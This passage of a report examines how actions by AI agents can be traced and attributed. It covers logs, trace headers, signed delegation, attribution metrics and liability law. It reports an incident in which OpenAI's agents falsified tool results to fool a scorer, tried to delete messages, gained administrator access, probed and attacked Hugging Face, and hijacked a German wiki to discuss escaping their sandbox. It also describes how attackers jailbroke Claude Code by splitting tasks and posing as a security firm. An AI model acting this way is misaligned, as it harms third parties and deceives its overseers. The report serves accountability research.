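This is good evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the board, but it points to a flaw in the test rather than to a single prompt. Agents that joined later were also responding to earlier agents' posts.

Investigators who could read the agents' written reasoning still disagreed about the agents' motives. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most already had the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI also acknowledges this belief in its summary, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

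The principal was much easier to identify than the responsible agent or prompt. Every agent on the board was running in one of OpenAI's own tests, so once the companies linked their investigations, they knew whose agents these were. Agents from several operators could use a similar board on a public website, and identifying one operator would then not be enough to establish who was responsible.

### Following 1,200 agents through their transcripts

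METR's investigation shows how much work it takes to trace an action past the company to individual agents. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

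Investigators traced messages on the board to the agents that had written and read them. To check how complete their collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, although the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it, partly because sandboxes had sometimes reset and lost recent history.

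The researchers first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI.

The investigators estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. They could not rule out a small contribution from other models. They also could not find out why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

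The records were not entirely reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had deliberately falsified results so that a tool appeared to return something it had not. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. METR could not rule out having missed subtler falsifications.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be correct if nobody altered the log but it accurately recorded a false result, which would still mislead an investigator who relied on it. Agents also tried to delete messages from the board. METR saw no attempt succeed, but OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it.

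The researchers could not read all the material themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that they sometimes did not notice for a while, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively when it proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code under a misleading description. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

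These problems are consistent with the poor results of failure attribution on long logs. METR also could not test its conclusions by rerunning the agents, because OpenAI had locked away the main model after the incident. The overall figures, such as the number of agents that took part, are probably more reliable than any single account of why an agent acted.

OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from its report. METR states that the removals did not affect anything important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR did not check OpenAI's own account of the incident, and the events of May were outside the scope of its review.

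### Activity that outsiders found

In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents were probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes two compromised user accounts and unusually formatted files sent to the company's servers. OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used someone else's credential on 13 May to look for a file, but researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the activity went further.

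The discovery came about four months after the event. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the probing had led to a breach or formed part of the July attack. The outside experts based their attribution partly on resemblance, and one said that the behaviour matched the agents' known conduct "to a tee". Resemblance is weaker evidence than a matching credential because other agents might behave the same way, but here OpenAI's own disclosure of the events of 13 May supports the attribution.

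Another group of researchers found that agents had turned a little-used German programming wiki into a message board. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports more than 15,000 edits in May and June, which went undetected until late August. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages, posted under 3,700 names the agents had chosen for themselves.

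Those names can't be used to count the agents, since one agent can use several names and several agents can share one. Many of the agents also identified themselves as OpenAI's, which is a useful lead but weak proof on a site that anyone can edit. OpenAI provided better confirmation by acknowledging the activity after weeks of silence, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*.

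Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees learned of their agents' role in malicious activity on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after an AI safety group called the Nightingale Collective had found it. The evidence was presumably in OpenAI's logs, but nobody had connected it with the activity on RubyGems.

### An espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

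Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in mid-September 2025. It spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts involved and notified the organisations affected. The attackers had aimed at about 30 targets and succeeded against a few. They had divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless, and told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm.

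Because the attackers used hosted accounts, Anthropic could read the model calls and follow them to the victims. Hugging Face had to work in the opposite direction, without knowing which vendor to ask. But identifying the accounts did not by itself show who was behind them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but published little technical evidence that outsiders could use to check this.

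### The incidents nobody has traced

By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was still searching through about 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). This is attribution in reverse, because the operator starts with its own agents and looks for the people they affected. This approach can find cases that no victim has reported, but only among agents whose records the operator kept.

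Outside volunteers were also still finding new sites, well beyond the German wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Reuters lists a chemistry wiki a schoolteacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish technology workers and a hobbyists' site about text-editing software. The sites' owners did not return its reporters' messages. There may be nobody watching sites like these closely enough to notice an agent, let alone ask a vendor about it.

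The published cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often tracing succeeds, because they exclude incidents that nobody detected. They also make tracing look faster than it is. Delays ranged from nine days for the July intrusion to about four months for the May probing, but an average of these delays would leave out every incident that remains untraced.

The cases also come from unusual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic keep extensive logs, have security teams and published accounts of attacks in which their own models took part. An operator who runs an openly available model on private computers and wants to stay hidden may do none of these things. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to such an operator, nobody would have called about the stolen credentials, and the investigation might have got no further than it had by 16 July.

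Chocron and colleagues' canary protocol might have shortened the nine days if Hugging Face had planted a mark while the agents were still active and OpenAI had been able to search the logs of both its internal tests and its customers' sessions. The protocol would not have helped the owners of the German wiki, who would first have had to notice the agents.

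## Records of who delegated what, and who answers for it

OpenAI and Hugging Face took days to connect their investigations because neither company's logs pointed to the other's. Software engineers can link logs in advance by having every program pass on an identifier with each request. A digital signature can add proof of who authorised the request. Both methods work only if operators take part, and neither settles who should be liable for the harm.

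### An identifier that travels with each request

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, has a common format for such identifiers. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a header, a line of information that software attaches to a web request. The header contains a trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole job, and a parent identifier, which changes with each new request. In the misdirected payment case, with invented and shortened identifiers, it would work as follows:

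1. The bookkeeper's request arrives without a header. The assistant's software creates the trace identifier 7f and logs the request as a1.
2. The assistant asks the research agent for the bank details. It sends 7f and b1, and logs that b1 came from a1.
3. The research agent requests the web page. It sends 7f and c1, and logs that c1 came from b1.
4. The assistant tells the payment agent to pay the supplier. It sends 7f and b2, and logs that b2 came from a1.
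5. The payment agent orders the transfer. It sends 7f and d1, and logs that d1 came from b2.

An investigator who starts from d1 can look up b2 in the payment agent's log and a1 in the assistant's log, and so reach the bookkeeper. This involves no guesswork, unlike matching packet times.

But that path skips the research agent, because that agent never ordered the transfer. A search for 7f would also find the research agent's records, but the identifiers don't show that the account number came from its report. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of traces, which record what each step did but not what it relied on.

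The full path also exists only in the participants' logs. A second header lets each tracing system add its own entry, but a system that handles the job twice overwrites its earlier entry. An investigator therefore has to get each operator's logs.

Those logs may be incomplete, because busy services often record only a sample of requests. Suppose three operators each record one request in ten. If they choose independently, only one job in 1,000 will appear in all three logs. The W3C header has a flag showing whether the sender is probably recording the request. If the other operators follow the first one's choice, one job in ten will appear in all three logs.

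Services can ignore the flag, and W3C warns that an attacker could set it on a flood of requests to run up a service's recording costs, or forge trace identifiers so that unrelated jobs appear to be one. The header helps honest operators find faults, but it does not prove who sent a request.

### Permission that narrows at each hop

A digital signature provides better proof because anyone with the signer's public key can check that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly that text. A signed delegation states who gives the permission, who receives it, what actions it covers and when it expires. For example, the firm might sign a statement that the assistant may pay a certain supplier up to £5,000 before Friday.

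The assistant should not pass all of that authority to its helpers. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose that each agent pass on only the permissions that the next one needs. The research agent could read web pages but not spend money, while the payment agent could make one transfer. If *P*₀ is the set of actions the firm allows and each later *P* is the set allowed at one hop, the last agent may do only what lies in

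*P*₀ ∩ *P*₁ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

where ∩ means that an action must belong to every set.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest enforcing this with existing designs for access tokens, such as macaroons. A macaroon contains a list of restrictions and a short code, called a tag. Whoever adds a restriction computes a new tag:

new tag = HMAC(old tag, new restriction)

HMAC is a function that combines a secret with a text and is infeasible to reverse. In the payment case, the bank would create the first tag with a secret key. The assistant could add the restriction "one transfer only" and give the payment agent the new tag but not the old one. The payment agent could add further restrictions, but it could not remove the assistant's restriction without the old tag. The bank would recompute the tags from its secret key and reject the request if the last one did not match the tag it received.

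The tag proves that nobody has removed a restriction, but it does not show who added each one, since anyone who held the previous tag could have added it. Attributing the delegation would also require each party to sign its own part.

Signed statements can also travel back up the chain. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the task to C, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report, along with C's signed statement. A can then verify who made each statement without monitoring C directly, but still has to trust B's check. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a third party could certify that check.

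None of this would necessarily have stopped the misdirected payment. The bank could have refused the transfer if the permission had named the right account, but the firm didn't know that account and had sent a research agent to find it. A permission to pay "the supplier" would probably have passed every signature check, because the payment agent had authority to pay and treated the stranger's account as the supplier's. The signatures would show that the firm authorised a payment, but not why the money went to the stranger.

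### How far the standards have got

The W3C header is a finished standard, but it doesn't guarantee an unbroken trace. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) explains that traces often break because a program along the way loses the information or starts a new trace. In August 2025, a revised version of the header was a Candidate Recommendation, a stage before final approval.

Operators also need to agree on what to write in their logs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, is developing common names for the operations of agents and models. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development". The project moved this work to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

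Many services manage permissions with OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password. A 2020 extension lets a token name both the user and the program acting for them, and list the programs that acted earlier. Services must base access decisions on the current program and treat the earlier ones as information only, though an investigator might find that history useful. Engineers have circulated drafts that adapt OAuth to AI agents, but these are not standards.

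The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on how to identify and authorise AI agents and asked for comments.

The protocols that agents already use cover only parts of the problem. Tomašev and colleagues reviewed several of them:

| Protocol | Purpose | Useful for tracing | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connects models to tools and data | A single channel in which to log tool calls | Narrower permissions within a tool, and support for long delegation chains |
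| Agent2Agent | Lets agents find one another and exchange tasks | Task records and status updates | A standard place for a chain of signatures |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Lets agents spend a principal's money | Signed spending limits and an audit trail | Checks on the quality of the work, and a way to recover a payment |

### Measuring a broken chain

Nian and colleagues give an example of a log that is accurate but inadequate. Agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A began the task or that B chose the add-on during the task. An investigator who relied on this log would see B as the source of the whole event.

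The researchers propose two measures for such gaps. For each action, they list the chain of responsibility from whoever carried it out back to the principal. They then count how many links an investigator can recover from the log without a break, starting from the action. Attribution Completeness is the share of relevant actions whose entire chain is recoverable:

AC = actions with a complete chain / all relevant actions

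Attribution Chain Depth is the average length of the recoverable part:

ACD = total length of recoverable chains / all relevant actions

In the payment case, the agents took five relevant actions:

| Action | Chain of responsibility | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks for the bank details | Assistant, firm | 2 |
| The research agent opens the page | Research agent, assistant, firm | 3 |
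| The research agent reports the false number | Research agent, assistant, firm | 3 |
| The assistant orders the payment | Assistant, firm | 2 |
| The payment agent transfers the money | Payment agent, assistant, firm | 3 |

With complete records, AC is 5/5, or 1, and ACD is 13/5, or 2.6. Now suppose the log has lost the assistant's order to the payment agent. An investigator can recover nothing about that action, and can trace the transfer only as far as the payment agent. The other three chains are complete, so

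AC = 3/5 = 0.6

ACD = (2 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 1)/5 = 1.8

The effect of losing a single record depends on which one it is:

| Missing record | AC | ACD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| The research agent's visit to the page | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| The assistant's order to the payment agent | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| The firm's original request | 0 | 1.6 |

Losing the record of the firm's request reduces AC to zero because every chain leads back to that request, although an investigator could still trace each action to the assistant. Losing the record of the visit to the web page has the smallest effect on both scores, yet that record is most likely to explain the false number. The scores measure how well a log shows who was acting for whom. The stranger who wrote the planted instruction isn't in any of the chains, so even a perfect score would not help an investigator find them.

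ACD also depends on chain length, so a score of 1.8 could mean nearly complete records in one system and poor ones in another. Nian and colleagues use it only as a diagnostic and leave it out of their test of whether a system is auditable.

### What the experiments measured

Nian and colleagues ran experiments on separate parts of the problem, using tools they had built themselves, but did not calculate either measure for a working system.

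One of these tools, Aegis (unrelated to the collection of failed agent runs with the same name), checks an agent's tool calls before they take effect and keeps a signed record of each. In 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model typically takes to answer. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. For attribution, however, it reliably recorded only the program that made the call and the session it belonged to, not the full chain of delegation.

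Each Aegis record includes a hash, a short code computed from the previous record. If someone later changes a record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. The signatures let an outsider check the records without trusting the system that produced them. But signing an old log cannot rule out changes made before it was signed, and a protected record can still be false if an agent lied when the software made it.

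Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant record contains, nobody can tell from the log whether an agent broke the rule. For example, if the log has no field for the payment agent's check of new account numbers, nobody can tell from it whether the agent broke a rule requiring that check, no matter how many other events the log contains.

Another experiment dealt with missing logs. The researchers slightly altered how agents chose their words, so that someone with the right keys could later work out which agent wrote each part of a combined text. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text's tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all identifying information, the agent-level attribution score fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with at most 4% for the methods they compared it with. If that score is the share of correct answers,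 random guessing among so few agents would do about as well.

### Turning records into shares of responsibility

Even a complete delegation record shows only who asked whom. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that systems should also have provenance that provides a measure of each party's contribution to a harm, bases that measure on records of what happened, and is available early enough for someone to intervene.

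They define a party's causal contribution as

κ = *P*(harm | what happened) − *P*(harm | the same events without the party's relevant decisions)

A party is responsible in proportion to κ, but only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The standard is what an informed actor in that role should have expected, so a company can't escape responsibility by avoiding safety tests. Any share not assigned to individual parties goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance by setting standards or arranging compensation.

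Suppose the events in the payment case made the loss 80% likely. If the software company had filtered out hidden instructions, the loss would have been 10% likely, so the company's κ is 0.70. If the firm had required a check of new account numbers, the loss would have been 45% likely, so the firm's κ is 0.35. Provided both could have foreseen the loss, the company is twice as responsible as the firm. If institutions bear 10% of the responsibility, the company bears 60% and the firm 30%. If institutions bear 40%, the company bears 40% and the firm 20%. The formula determines the ratio between the two parties but not how much institutions should bear.

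It also has trouble when causes overlap, as with the two research agents that report the same false number. If they belonged to different operators, both operators would have a κ of zero and bear no responsibility. Hu and colleagues also divide responsibility only among those who develop, deploy or maintain parts of the system, which leaves out the stranger, an attacker who only wrote a web page.

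The researchers admit that nobody can observe κ directly, and propose estimating it from logs, reruns and controlled tests. As a first step, they trained monitors to predict from the early part of an agent's run whether the run would fail. On four benchmarks, the monitors did much better than both random scoring and a language model without special training.

That result supports early warning more than attribution, because predicting failure is easier than measuring how much one party's decisions contributed to it. In one example, the monitor gave a run a 51% risk of failure after a poorly chosen search, at a point typically about a quarter of the way through a run. Hu and colleagues link this to an add-on developer who had not set proper limits on searches. The link is plausible, but they did not test whether such limits would have reduced the risk.

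### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues offer a way to compensate a user without tracing every link. They start from ordinary subcontracting, where if A hires B and B hires C, A holds B liable for C's mistakes, and B can then seek compensation from C. In a long chain, each party has to pursue the next, and the user may have no practical way to find out what went wrong several steps away.

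One proposal is to use contracts to set points in the chain in advance, called liability firebreaks. An agent that reaches one must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. An agent has no assets to pay damages with, so in practice its operator would have to accept the liability.

In the payment case, a firebreak might apply whenever an agent proposes to pay a new account. If the software company accepted liability, the firm could recover its money without knowing about the research agent or the web page. Otherwise, the assistant would have to show the bookkeeper the account number and ask for approval. Signed spending limits like those in the Agent Payments Protocol could cap the amount at risk, making the liability easier to insure.

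The second option could shift the loss back to the user. A bookkeeper who receives 50 approval requests a day may stop reading them, and would then be responsible for a payment they had no real chance to check. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to a chain merely to absorb liability, and recommend asking for approval only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They have not tested firebreaks, so nobody knows how often operators would accept the liability or how much they would charge for it.

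Firebreaks also protect only people who have a contract. The bookkeeper's firm has one with the software company, but the owners of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over had no agreement with the agents' operator. They would still need to find out whose agents had used their site and then rely on the general law.

### Privacy, cost and agents that take no part

Records that make agents traceable also expose the people and companies that use them. A service that receives several requests with the same trace identifier can link them and draw conclusions about the caller. W3C considers this risk more theoretical than practical, and forbids personal information in trace headers. It also lets services protect themselves by starting a new trace, but if they do this when a request passes between companies, the trace breaks where an investigator most needs it. An operator may also not want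 its client to know which supplier it uses.

Logs are more sensitive than headers because they may contain the text of users' requests. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with data protection laws that bar companies from keeping more personal data than they need. They suggest encrypting or removing parts of the log, or keeping only hashes, but have not established which methods would preserve enough evidence. In the payment case, a hash of the web page would let an investigator confirm that a surviving copy was genuine. But if the stranger had since changed the page and nobody had a copy, the investigator could not recover the planted instruction from the hash.

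Aegis adds little delay, which suggests that signing records takes few resources, but storing everything and checking the work at every hop could take many more. Tomašev and colleagues worry that careful verification could become a luxury, and that agents competing on price would skip it. They suggest compulsory minimum checks for tasks such as payments. Hu and colleagues answer the objection about cost by arguing that lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than lack of speed does. Their evidence, from business surveys and experience with self-driving cars, doesn't show whether the benefits of full provenance would exceed its cost.

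Agents outside the scheme are harder to trace. An operator who wants to stay hidden can remove the trace header, and an agent that leaves a note on a public website sends no request to the agents that later read it. If many agents share a key, as OpenAI's agents shared a credential, a valid signature does not show which of them acted. A bank could refuse any agent without a valid delegation, but a wiki that anyone can edit would have to give up that openness to do the same.

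### Whom the law holds responsible

In law, an agent is normally a person or company that acts for a principal. The principal is generally responsible for what the agent does within the authority the agent has or reasonably appears to have. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty or pay damages, and any claim has to be brought against a person or company behind it.

A Canadian tribunal applied this reasoning in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger for negligent misrepresentation. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. The case was also simple in one respect, because the passenger dealt directly with the airline's website.

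When several operators are involved, a claimant may have to show which of them breached a duty and so caused the loss. In the payment case, a delegation record could help show that the software company had taken on the job of finding the account, and an action log could show whether its agent had skipped a check. Neither record would prove that the company should have foreseen hidden instructions on web pages, although published research on such attacks would make this harder for the company to deny.

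The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made some of this easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume a causal link in certain cases. It later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to a system. Hu and colleagues argue that even the directive's presumption of fault would not have worked for harm that arises only from how components interact.

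The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and does not require proof of negligence. But only individuals can claim under it, for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data, so it would not help a firm whose money went to the wrong account.

The EU AI Act requires companies to keep records only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or to assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and their providers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An assistant that pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk. The duties also apply only to each system's own logs, and do not require a common identifier linking them to another operator's.

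The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Two British parliamentary committees have pointed out gaps in the law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, and recommends placing responsibility on those best able to prevent harm. That criticism is also a reason for caution about liability firebreaks, because a powerful vendor could use the same kind of contract to shift liability to a smaller operator.

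In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the regulation of AI, including mandatory incident reporting, and liability and redress. A duty to report incidents could help people who have no contract with an agent's operator, because they might learn whose agent had harmed them without tracing it themselves.
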